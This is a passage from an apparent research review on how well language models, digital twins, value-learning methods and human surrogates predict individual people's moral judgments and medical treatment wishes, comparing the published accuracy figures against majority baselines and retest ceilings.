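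In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied how well a language model's repeated answers match the verdicts of a divided crowd. They started with 22,451 posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole?" and had a language model retell them without the forum's typical phrases. To make it harder for the tested models to rely on memory, they kept only the 1,618 posts that the model no longer identified as coming from the forum. For each dilemma, they collected as many verdicts from each tested model as they had from people, about 32 on average, and compared the share of model verdicts that called the behavior acceptable with the share of human verdicts that did.

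The gap averaged 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. A panel that combined the answers of ten models had the smallest gap, at 22 points. All of them did well when at least 90 percent of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the gap grew to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, because the models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable."

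These results are modest. The GPT models' average gap of about 25 points is the same as that of a program that always gave the majority's verdict. Such a program would be 45 points off on a dilemma that divides people 55 to 45, and 5 points off on one that divides them 95 to 5. Its gap would average about 25 points because the dilemmas were spread fairly evenly between an even split and full agreement.

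The same program would predict about 75 percent of individual commenters' verdicts, which is roughly the crowd ceiling for these dilemmas. A model that gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as the crowd, would match the division of opinion perfectly and have no gap, but it would predict only about 67 percent of individual verdicts.

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons models and people gave. Ten values, including autonomy and care, made up 82 percent of the values the models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35 percent of theirs. The researchers then prompted the models with different sets of values, drawn according to how often people mention them in dilemmas on the same topic. This improved the match with people by 64 percent.

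The models' verdicts, and therefore their accuracy scores, also depend partly on how the story is told and how the question is asked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from the forum, along with edited versions. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as would change if the models were given the same post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 percent. The format of the question mattered even more. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, a model gave the same verdict across three formats only 36 percent of the time. Unusual verdicts are more common in that sample than on the forum, so the figure would probably be higher for typical posts.

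### How other people's verdicts affect a judgment

Forum users can read earlier comments before giving their own verdicts, so the labels may not be independent opinions. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured how much information about other people's views changes a person's judgment. Each of 2,159 participants judged two of 135 dilemmas from the forum and stated how confident they were. Some participants then learned how Reddit users had divided on the dilemma, how certain the users on each side had sounded, or both, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged the dilemma again.

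The table shows how often a judgment weakened (the person changed their verdict or became less confident) and how often it strengthened (the person became more confident). The second column excludes people who were already at maximum confidence.

| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Division of opinion | 15.9% | 25.9% |
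| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Participants were more likely to waver when more users disagreed with them. Those who learned they were in the minority wavered less often if their own side had sounded at least as certain as the majority. They saw no arguments, so the numbers alone were enough to influence them.

Forum commenters can read other people's verdicts before giving their own, which makes it harder to predict individuals' judgments from forum data. Suppose Ana would privately blame a poster but softens her verdict after seeing that most commenters don't. A model trained on her public verdicts would overestimate how much she agrees with the majority. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to a post, partly to make the verdicts more independent, but people could still read other replies before writing their own.

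### Predicting a particular commenter

Some users have left hundreds of verdicts on the forum, enough to train a model for each user. Lee and Goldwasser (2022), in *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, did this for 30 of the most active commenters. Their main test used 14,391 verdicts, 298 to 965 per person, grouped into "acceptable" and "unacceptable."

Their method assumes that people apply similar values to similar situations. Someone who often writes about caring properly for pets, for instance, may condemn a person who neglects a dog. The researchers sorted posts into 20 topics and, for each topic, kept the six earlier comments by each person that had the most words related to morality. For a new post, the model finds the matching topic and learns how much weight to give each of the six comments. It then uses the weighted comments to weigh rules of thumb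 about the situation and predicts the person's verdict.

The table shows macro F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.8 |
| Classifier trained on the person's verdicts | 58.6 |
| The same, with further training on a larger set of verdicts | 59.1 |
| Full model with random numbers in place of the comments | 59.2 |
| Earlier comments, all weighted equally | 60.2 |
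| Earlier comments, weighted by relevance, without rules of thumb | 60.8 |
| Full model | 61.1 |

The full model scored 1.9 points higher than the version with random numbers, a small but statistically significant improvement. This is the fairest measure of what a person's earlier comments added, since the two versions have the same structure. About half of the improvement comes from having the comments at all, and most of the rest comes from learning which ones are relevant.

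Knowing the person may add more than 1.9 points. Even the simplest classifier learned from that person's past verdicts, so this knowledge may account for some of its ten-point lead over guessing. The rest comes from recognizing behavior that most people would condemn, and the scores don't show how much comes from each. The scores are macro F1, so they can't be compared directly with accuracy. Always predicting "acceptable" would have been right for 68 percent of the verdicts, but its macro F1 would be only about 41 because it never identifies an "unacceptable" one.

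Comparing the models with the verdicts of other commenters on the same posts would separate the two sources. If most commenters excuse the author and a model still correctly predicts that Ana will not, it has learned something about Ana. Lee and Goldwasser did not include this baseline, so their results don't show whether 61 is higher or lower than the crowd's verdict alone would score.

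## Language models that answer as a particular person

Lee and Goldwasser's models learned from what forum users had written about earlier posts. Other researchers give a general-purpose language model much more information about a person, such as a two-hour interview or hundreds of survey answers, and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Most of these questions are about politics, personality or everyday decisions, but a few studies include enough moral questions to analyze separately.

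### From personal data to a predicted answer

To build a digital twin of Ana, researchers write her data out as text and put it in the prompt with an instruction to imitate her. They then add a question Ana has answered, list the possible answers, and compare the model's choice with hers. Twins of different people are usually the same model with different personal data in the prompt. Some researchers first fine-tune the model by training it further on other people's data and answers.

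The simplest twins receive only a dozen or so demographic facts, such as age, education, religion and political party. Others receive the person's answers to a long survey or the transcript of an interview. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a "lossy representation," because no set of data captures a whole person. Surveys and interviews take hours to collect, so it matters how much they improve predictions over demographics, or over giving the same prediction for everyone.

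### Two hundred answers from one person

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, politics, trust and morality. They turned the answers of about 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death," and called the resulting dataset IndieValueCatalog. In their main test, they gave a model 200 of a person's statements and had it pick that person's statements on 39 other questions. They did this for 800 people, with three different sets of 39 questions.

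The table shows accuracy in two versions of the test. In the first, the researchers grouped similar answers so that most questions had only two options. The second kept the finer distinctions.

| Predictor | Grouped answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| The majority's answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o, no personal data | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
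| GPT-4o, 200 answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| The most similar of 1,600 other people | 70.4% | 54.4% |
| The most similar of all other people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small model trained on other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Even with 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o was slightly less accurate than the majority baseline. With detailed answers, it did worse when given the 200 answers than when given demographics alone. Yet the 200 answers contained plenty of information about the person. A much simpler method was right 73.7 percent of the time by finding the people whose answers most often matched Ana's and predicting whatever most of them said. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 54.3 percent before training and 74.7 percent afterward.

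These two methods had an advantage over GPT-4o because they could learn how other people had answered the question, while GPT-4o had to infer this from its general knowledge. Similarly, in the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, 20 past choices hardly helped language models, although a small network learned a lot from them.

GPT-4o did better on ethical questions. With grouped answers, it predicted 77.8 percent of them correctly when it saw the person's other answers and 65.5 percent when it had no personal data, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The other models in the test scored between 68.3 and 79.4 percent with personal answers. But opinion may be more one-sided on these questions than on others, so the majority baseline could also be higher than 65 percent. Part of the 12-point gain also comes from learning what survey respondents typically think, which a model can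 learn from any one person's two hundred answers.

The World Values Survey interviews each person only once, so these data can't show how close any of the methods came to the person ceiling.

### What interviews and surveys add

The language models in that test date from 2024. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report results for a 2026 model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have revised heavily since 2024. An AI voice interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, covering their life stories, work, health, money, religion and politics. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, twice, two weeks apart.

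The original version used GPT-4o and attracted attention because its twins predicted people's answers 85 percent as accurately as people reproduced their own answers when retested. The revised version drops 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, leaving 150. The table shows how often each kind of twin picked the person's exact answer.

| Information given to the twin | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
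|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Survey answers and interview | 68.3% | 72.8% |

Always predicting the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time. Demographics added almost nothing to that accuracy, while the survey and interview together added 13.5 points. Used alone, neither the survey nor the interview was better than the other. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time.

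Dividing accuracy by retest agreement makes all of these results look better than they are. After this adjustment, the interview twins score 83 percent with GPT-4o and 88 percent with Claude Opus 5.5, but the majority baseline, which uses no information about the person, would score 75 percent.

A range for the person ceiling gives a better comparison. If Ana gives her most likely answer to a question with probability m, two of her answers to it agree with a probability between m² and m, however many options there are. Retest agreement of 79.5 percent therefore implies a person ceiling between 79.5 and 89 percent, assuming that people answer independently each time. Measured from the majority baseline, the best twins are 45 to 67 percent complete and the demographic twins about 5 percent.

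Claude Opus 5.5 was about 4 points more accurate than GPT-4o whatever information it received. Rich personal data improved accuracy over demographics by 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Claude Opus 5.5, so the newer model apparently guessed better in general but gained little more from the personal data.

Learning from other people's answers to the same questions helped a little more. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers. It reached 75.2 percent from interviews and surveys, but only 62.2 percent from demographics. A decision-tree method with no language model reached 72.6 percent from survey answers and demographics.

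### Abortion, suicide and sharing money

Park and colleagues report GPT-4o's results for each moral question in the General Social Survey. The correlations in the table are across people, so they measure how well the twins distinguish people who approve from those who don't. Retest agreement can be calculated by dividing the twins' accuracy by their accuracy relative to the retest.

| Question | Accuracy | Correlation | Retest agreement |
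|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion when the woman's health is in danger | 92% | 0.27 | 96% |
| Abortion after rape | 90% | 0.48 | 95% |
| Abortion for any reason | 79% | 0.56 | 90% |
| Suicide by someone with an incurable disease | 79% | 0.40 | 89% |
| Suicide by someone who has gone bankrupt | 75% | 0.05 | 88% |
| Doctors ending an incurable patient's life | 74% | 0.35 | 90% |
| The death penalty for murder | 67% | 0.37 | 87% |

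The twins correctly predicted people's answers about suicide after bankruptcy three-quarters of the time, but they barely distinguished people who would accept it from those who wouldn't. Participants gave the same answer 88 percent of the time when asked again, so inconsistency can't explain this. The twins were much better at distinguishing people's views on abortion for any reason. One likely explanation is that views on abortion are closely tied to religion and politics, which the interview covered. The person ceiling is at least as high as retest agreement, so accuracy could improve by at least 11 points on abortion for any reason and 20 points on the death penalty.

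Participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they could share money with a stranger, return a stranger's trust, or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions were off by 0.27 on average with demographics and 0.29 with the survey and interview. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. The two-hour interview therefore didn't help predict who would be generous. In van Baar and colleagues' trust game, by contrast, a student's earlier choices predicted their later ones well. People's past choices in a game may predict how they will play better than what they say about their lives.

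One experiment in the study tested whether people judge the same harm to be greater when it is intentional. The effect was 0.41 standard deviations among participants, 0.81 among twins with both survey and interview data, and 2.52 among demographic twins. Richer data reduced the exaggeration, but the effect was still about twice as large as it was among participants. These results are about group averages, so they don't show which participants judged intentional harm more severely.

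### The same twins on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. Each participant spent almost two and a half hours answering. The researchers left 88 of the questions out of the data they gave the twins, the language models that answered as each participant. Half of the 88 questions came from classic experiments on biases in judgment, and the rest asked whether participants would buy various products. Participants answered these questions again at least two weeks later.

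The twins used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and scored 71.7 percent, about 88 percent of the retest agreement of 81.7 percent. Other models and ways of presenting the data made little difference. Random answers scored 59.2 percent, which is already 72 percent of the retest figure. Toubia and colleagues did not compare the twins with the majority's answers or with demographic twins.

One of the held-out questions is close to a moral dilemma, because it sets harm caused by acting against harm caused by doing nothing. A flu kills 10 percent of those who catch it, and a vaccine against it kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of their twins. With so few refusals, the twins' answers could match those of at most 59 percent of participants, hardly better than the roughly 55 percent achieved by predicting that everyone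 accepts. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave the same data to six other models, most of them open, and reported refusal rates for five of them, ranging from 0.2 to 9.4 percent.

In another case, participants judged a physician's decision to operate more favorably when the patient survived than when the patient died. The twins approved of the decision either way.

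Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then tested the twins on questions written for other purposes. The team included some of the researchers behind Twin-2K-500. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original participants, measuring 164 outcomes on subjects such as fairness, hiring by algorithm, privacy and sharing misinformation. This time, they compared the full twins with simpler alternatives.

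| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were no more accurate than the demographic ones, since the difference of 0.002 was not statistically significant. Nearly nine-tenths of their lead over random answers needed no information about the person at all. Their correlation with people's answers was higher than that of the demographic twins, but still low. With bell-shaped answers, a correlation of 0.20 would correctly place someone above or below the median about 56 percent of the time. (The model without personal data has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

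Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off did best, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.23. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are now outdated too, so these results don't rule out better performance from the models of late 2026.

The twins did not clearly predict answers to moral questions better or worse than answers to other questions. Correlations were higher for outcomes about conflict or helping others, but lower for political questions and for questions where one answer makes a better impression. These last questions are a particular concern for moral judgment because the twins tended to choose the more respectable answer.

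### Why the studies disagree

Personal data improved accuracy by 12 points in the interview study and by almost nothing in the Columbia study. Part of the reason is how the researchers scored the answers. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the General Social Survey. In the two studies that used the Twin-2K-500 participants, "accuracy" means closeness:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

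If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and a model answering as her answers 6, the model scores 83 percent, because the two answers differ by one-sixth of the scale's range. A model can therefore get a high score by staying near the middle. If people's answers were spread evenly over a continuous scale, random answers would average 67 percent and always choosing the midpoint would average 75 percent.

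Measuring accuracy by how close predictions are to people's answers can also miss real improvements. Suppose, as in an example from Peng and colleagues, that Ana gives a 2 and Ben gives a 4. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, while full twins predict 3 for Ana and 5 for Ben. Every prediction is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the full twins rank Ben above Ana. On one question about feeling a lack of control, full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91.

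Correlations can be calculated across one person's answers or across people. Like aggregate fit, a correlation across one person's answers can be high for a twin that predicts the same answers for everyone, because nearly everybody rates helping a stranger above stealing. Zhang and Ma found medium to large correlations of this kind for the Twin-2K-500 tasks with at least three questions. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no higher than chance could produce. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, no improvement on the original twins.

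Scoring doesn't explain the whole disagreement, however. On General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, such as "too little," "about right" and "too much," the answers of Park and colleagues' best twins had a correlation of 0.64 with people's own answers, compared with 0.76 when people were retested. Their method estimates the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers. This usually gives a higher figure than a plain correlation, but the gap between 0.64 and 0.20 is too large for that to be the main reason.

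A more important reason is probably how closely the test questions resemble the data about the person. Park and colleagues checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates. Even after they removed these, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answer to four in ten. Similarly, a twin with survey data could predict a person's answer to one abortion question from their answers to others. Testing a twin this way is legitimate, and Kim and colleagues did in principle the same with the Moral Machine. But it measures how well a twin can fill gaps in a subject its data already cover, while the Columbia study included subjects that the data may hardly cover.

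Other results support this explanation. In Park and colleagues' study, the same interviews that predicted survey answers did not predict choices in the economic games. Zhang and Ma found that the most relevant answers predicted personality almost as well as the full set of data, while demographics did worse. A few dozen of Ana's earlier moral judgments might therefore predict her new ones better than hours of conversation about her life would, although none of these studies compared the two.

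### People far from the average

A digital twin is most useful for someone whose answers differ from the majority's, since the majority baseline already predicts everyone else. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested this with the personality scores of 125 Facebook users. They gave each user's posts to GPT-4 and three small open models, and asked each model to fill in a personality questionnaire as that user.

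GPT-4's estimates of users' openness to experience were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale. The error was only about 0.2 for the quarter of users who scored highest, but about 1.1 for the quarter who scored lowest. Most users in this sample were very open, so a model that predicted high openness for everyone would do well on average. When GPT-4 had no posts to read, its average error was only slightly larger, at 0.58. The models are old and the study did not include moral questions, but its method would suit them well, because a model that correctly predicts most people's view of lying could still be wrong about nearly everyone who holds the minority view.

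The Columbia twins' answers were also too close to typical. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a model without personal data than to those of the people the twins imitated. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest measuring progress partly by whether twins' answers vary as much as people's do.

Making predictions vary as much as people's real answers could be a misleading goal for predicting individuals. When a model knows little about someone, its best prediction is close to the average, as in the Moral Machine model that pulled Ana's weight on youth toward the group's. If predictions have a correlation of 0.20 with people's answers, the average squared error is smallest when the predictions vary only a fifth as much as the answers do. Spreading them out further without more information about each person would make the group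 look more realistic but the individual predictions less accurate.

Some groups are also harder to predict than others. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found that the accuracy of their best twins differed by 5.2 points between the political groups they predicted best and worst, compared with 7.9 points for demographic twins. But the groups also differed by up to 5.2 points in how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested, which may explain part of the best twins' gap.

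Researchers call it persona collapse when a population of simulated people gives answers that are too similar or fall into a few clusters. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, studied this in eight models, most of them small and open. They invented 1,144 people, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, hobbies and political views, and had the models answer as each of them. Compared with real people's answers to a personality questionnaire, the simulated answers typically formed tight clusters and missed parts of the human range. Adding more invented people did not fix this.

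Models that followed the descriptions closely exaggerated the traits described. In every model that reliably gave higher scores to people described as high on a trait, those scores were more than six standard deviations above the scores of people described as low on it. Psychologists call a difference of two standard deviations huge.

The invented people also rated 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale. To measure how varied the ratings were, Xiao and colleagues calculated the effective number of answers to each scenario:

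effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

Here p₁ is the share who chose the first rating, and so on. The result is 1 if everyone chooses the same rating and 5 if all five ratings are equally common. If 91 percent choose one rating and 9 percent another, it is 1.2. Qwen3-4B, the model whose ratings varied least, averaged 1.2 and gave the same rating for all 1,144 people on 17 of the scenarios. The model whose ratings varied most averaged 4.27.

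Political views explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in moral ratings in any model. No real people rated the scenarios for comparison, so it isn't clear how much politics should have mattered. A wide spread of ratings also doesn't show that a model treated people as individuals, because random ratings would vary even more. To separate differences between people from random variation in written self-introductions, the researchers had each model write three introductions as each invented person. Depending on the model, only 17 to 51 percent of the variation in language came from differences between people, and the rest came from differences between introductions by the same person. Repeating the moral scenarios in the same way would show how much of the variation in those ratings is also random.

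## What the limit means for learning a person's values

A digital twin only needs to predict what Ana would say, but an assistant that makes decisions for her also acts on its predictions. Value learning means inferring what a person values from their choices or judgments so that an AI system can act on those values. A common approach, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the values that best explain a person's past choices.

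No set of values explains anyone's choices perfectly, so these methods need an assumption about the choices that don't fit. The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this is the logistic choice rule. This assumption treats every departure from the inferred values as random noise.

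Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object that people also make systematic mistakes. Suppose Ana cares how long patients have waited for a kidney but tends to overlook it when she is in a hurry. A system that assumes her mistakes are random will underestimate how much waiting time matters to her.

### Four sources of error

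If an assistant predicts 80 percent of Ana's kidney choices correctly, its errors could come from four sources.

| Source of error | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ana wavers between two patients she values almost equally | Nothing, though repeating questions shows how large it is |
| Real change of mind | Ana comes to care more about waiting time | Recent answers (old ones can mislead) |
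| Features the model lacks | Ana considers whether a patient smokes, but the model has no data on smoking | Adding the feature |
| Too little data on the person | Ana has answered only eight questions | More answers from her, or pooling with other people's |

More answers of the same kind reliably reduce only the error from having too little data. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 predicted people's treatment choices with 53 percent accuracy after seeing five sample answers and 64 percent after ten, but then leveled off. The remaining errors weren't necessarily noise, because a better method might have learned more from the same answers, as small neural networks did in the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues.

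The line between noise and missing features also depends on what data the model has. Keswani and colleagues found that people wavered more on close calls and when they took more features into account, and concluded that the instability isn't just random noise. These patterns predict when Ana will waver, but not which patient she will pick that day. If her mood or tiredness affects her choice, a model with that data could predict some of what now looks random.

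### When to ask

Suppose an assistant makes 100 decisions for Ana, and it predicts her answer with 99 percent accuracy in 80 easy cases and 86 percent accuracy in 20 hard ones. These rates are close to the person ceilings for the repeated kidney choices in Boerstler and colleagues' second study. The expected number of errors is 0.8 in the easy cases and 2.8 in the hard ones, so the hard cases produce more than three-quarters of the 3.6 total errors. If the assistant has reached the ceiling, more data on Ana won't improve its predictions, but it can still ask her.

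Let p be the probability that the assistant is right about a case. If it decides alone, the expected cost is 1 − p times the cost of an error. If it asks and her answer settles the matter, it pays only the cost of asking. It should therefore ask if

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking

Suppose the assistant loses 10 points for an error and 1 for asking a question. Deciding a hard case alone loses it an average of 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 points, so it should ask. In an easy case the average loss is only 0.1 points, so it should decide alone.

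| Policy | Questions | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 3.6 | 36 |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ask only in hard cases | 20 | 0.8 | 28 |

Asking only in hard cases is the best of these policies when an error is between about 7 and 100 times as bad as asking a question. If errors are less serious than that, the assistant should never ask, and if they are more serious, it should always ask.

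To follow the rule, the assistant needs an accurate estimate of p for each case. If it had only its overall accuracy of 96.4 percent, it would calculate an expected loss of 0.36 points for every decision and never ask.

The rule also assumes that Ana's answer today is the right one. If the goal is instead to match her usual answer, an assistant at the person ceiling already does so every time. Asking her would make it less accurate, because she would depart from her usual answer in 14 percent of hard cases. But an assistant rarely knows her usual answer that well, and asking can help it learn. Asking is especially useful when the assistant has too little data, because her answer also improves later predictions. If Ana is only wavering, her answer settles the current case but teaches the assistant little.

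### Indecision as an answer

Ana may also have no preference. If she has to pick someone anyway, a value learner will treat her choice as evidence of one.

A 50 percent prediction can mean either that the assistant lacks information about Ana's view or that it has learned she is undecided. In the first case, it should ask her and let her say that she has no preference. In the second case, asking her to pick a patient only forces her to invent an answer.

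People can be undecided for different reasons. If Ana thinks two patients have equally good claims, either choice is fine by her standards, and a coin flip is reasonable. If she feels torn between two strong but different claims, she may want more time or want somebody else to decide. An assistant that records only "undecided" can't tell which response she would prefer.

### Which answer to match

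When Ana's answers change over time, the assistant needs a rule for which ones to match. Suppose she compares a patient who would gain more life with one who has waited longer. Over five sessions, the value she places on the first patient minus the value she places on the second falls steadily from +2 to −2. A model of the first session gives an 88 percent chance that she chooses the first patient, a model of the last session gives 12 percent, and a model that averages her weights gives 50 percent.

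Keswani and colleagues argue that what a model should try to match depends on why a person's answers changed. For people who came to rely more on one feature, the earlier answers are the better guide if they were tired and taking shortcuts, and the later answers are better if they were working out what they thought by making choices. For people who kept weighing many features, the researchers suggest either asking more questions until their preferences settle or matching their current preferences while pointing out the contradictions.

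Programmers can give recent choices more weight or use methods that tolerate random errors, but they need to know which kind of change they are dealing with. They can't tell from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

Averaging a person's answers works well when the changes between them are noise, as most reversals on sacrificial dilemmas seem to be. But if Ana's view has really changed, the average can describe a view she has never held.

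Another option is the answer Ana would give after careful reflection. This would exclude tired or careless choices, but nobody can observe it directly, and it may depend on which arguments she hears and in what order. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a well-known version by the philosopher John Rawls, called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments of particular cases until they are consistent. They describe such proposals as underdefined and disputed.

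### Separating values from mistakes

An assistant could predict Ana's reflective answers better if it could tell which of her choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone can't show this, even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce the same behavior.

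Suppose Ana always gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents. At least three explanations fit:

- She values helping patients with dependents and acts on it.
- She wants patients with fewer dependents to get the kidney, but always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She has no preference and follows a fixed habit.

The logistic choice rule has the same problem, because a difference in value of 2 with a slope of 1 gives the same probabilities as a difference of −2 with a slope of −1. The second version reverses everything Ana wants. (A difference of 1 with a slope of 2 also fits, but this is harmless because it leaves her preferences in the same order.)

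Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both Ana's values and her planner adds only a few characters to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The habit explanation is also about as simple as any can be, because it needs little more than a description of her behavior.

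A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, since it has to specify how strongly each bias affects a person in each situation. This claim is a conjecture, which the researchers support with evidence that people's judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

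Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning people's values. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and an AI system could use them too. One might be that people rarely do the opposite of what they want. The researchers call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't establish them. Asking Ana which choices were mistakes would help but wouldn't be enough, because people often fail to see their own biases, and they describe their values differently when the order of the questions changes.

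The problem is also less serious for a system that only predicts, because all three explanations give the same prediction of Ana's next choice. An assistant designed to improve on her choices has to decide between the explanations. When Ana ignores how many dependents a patient has, she may be taking a shortcut, or she may believe on principle that the number shouldn't matter. If the assistant mistakes her principle for a shortcut and corrects it, it will override the principle.

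### Relatives and treatment wishes

In medicine, someone often has to predict a patient's wishes because the patient can't be asked. If a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a relative or another surrogate, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by giving them and the patient the same hypothetical scenarios while the patient can still answer.

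*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment wishes with them. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), found a median accuracy of 71 percent, but it included a study in which earlier discussion was associated with much higher accuracy. Surrogates may also be influenced by what they would want themselves. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, October 2026) reported a study in which surrogates' own values seemed to affect their recommendations for patients with dementia.

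These accuracy figures are hard to interpret without a majority baseline. A 2013 study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, provides enough detail to calculate one for 200 pairs.

| Choice | Surrogates' accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
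| Clot-dissolving drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or an adaptive clinical trial | 49% | 58% |
| Average | 76.5% | 81% |

Always predicting the majority's choice would have been more accurate than the surrogates in every scenario. Five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug when the alternative was no treatment, and the surrogates identified only one of them.

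Shalowitz and colleagues (2007) proposed using such crowd predictions in hospitals in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Their rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. The rule uses no information about the individual, yet it was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier than average.

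### Patient preference predictors

The researchers hoped to improve on this rule with data on age, religion and other characteristics, an idea that became known as the patient preference predictor. Demographics predict individuals poorly, as the digital twin studies showed. Critics also objected that a prediction based on other people's preferences doesn't respect the patient's own reasons.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a personalized version, called the P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data, such as health records, emails and answers to questions about treatment. It would predict which treatment the patient wants, how certain they are, and how they would want the decision made, including how much to involve their family. It could therefore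 also make accurate predictions for patients who would rather leave the choice to a spouse.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. One of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

The closest test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographics, one on information likely to be in health records, and one on richer personal data. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6 percent.

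This is good evidence that a model can outperform partners on this question, but weaker evidence that personalization helps, because even the demographic model beat the partners. The accuracy also needs a baseline, since if 65 percent of people wanted resuscitation, predicting "yes" for everyone would come within 6 points of the best model. GPT-4 was similarly accurate, at about 70 percent, in Cheng and colleagues' two main experiments on treatment choices. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

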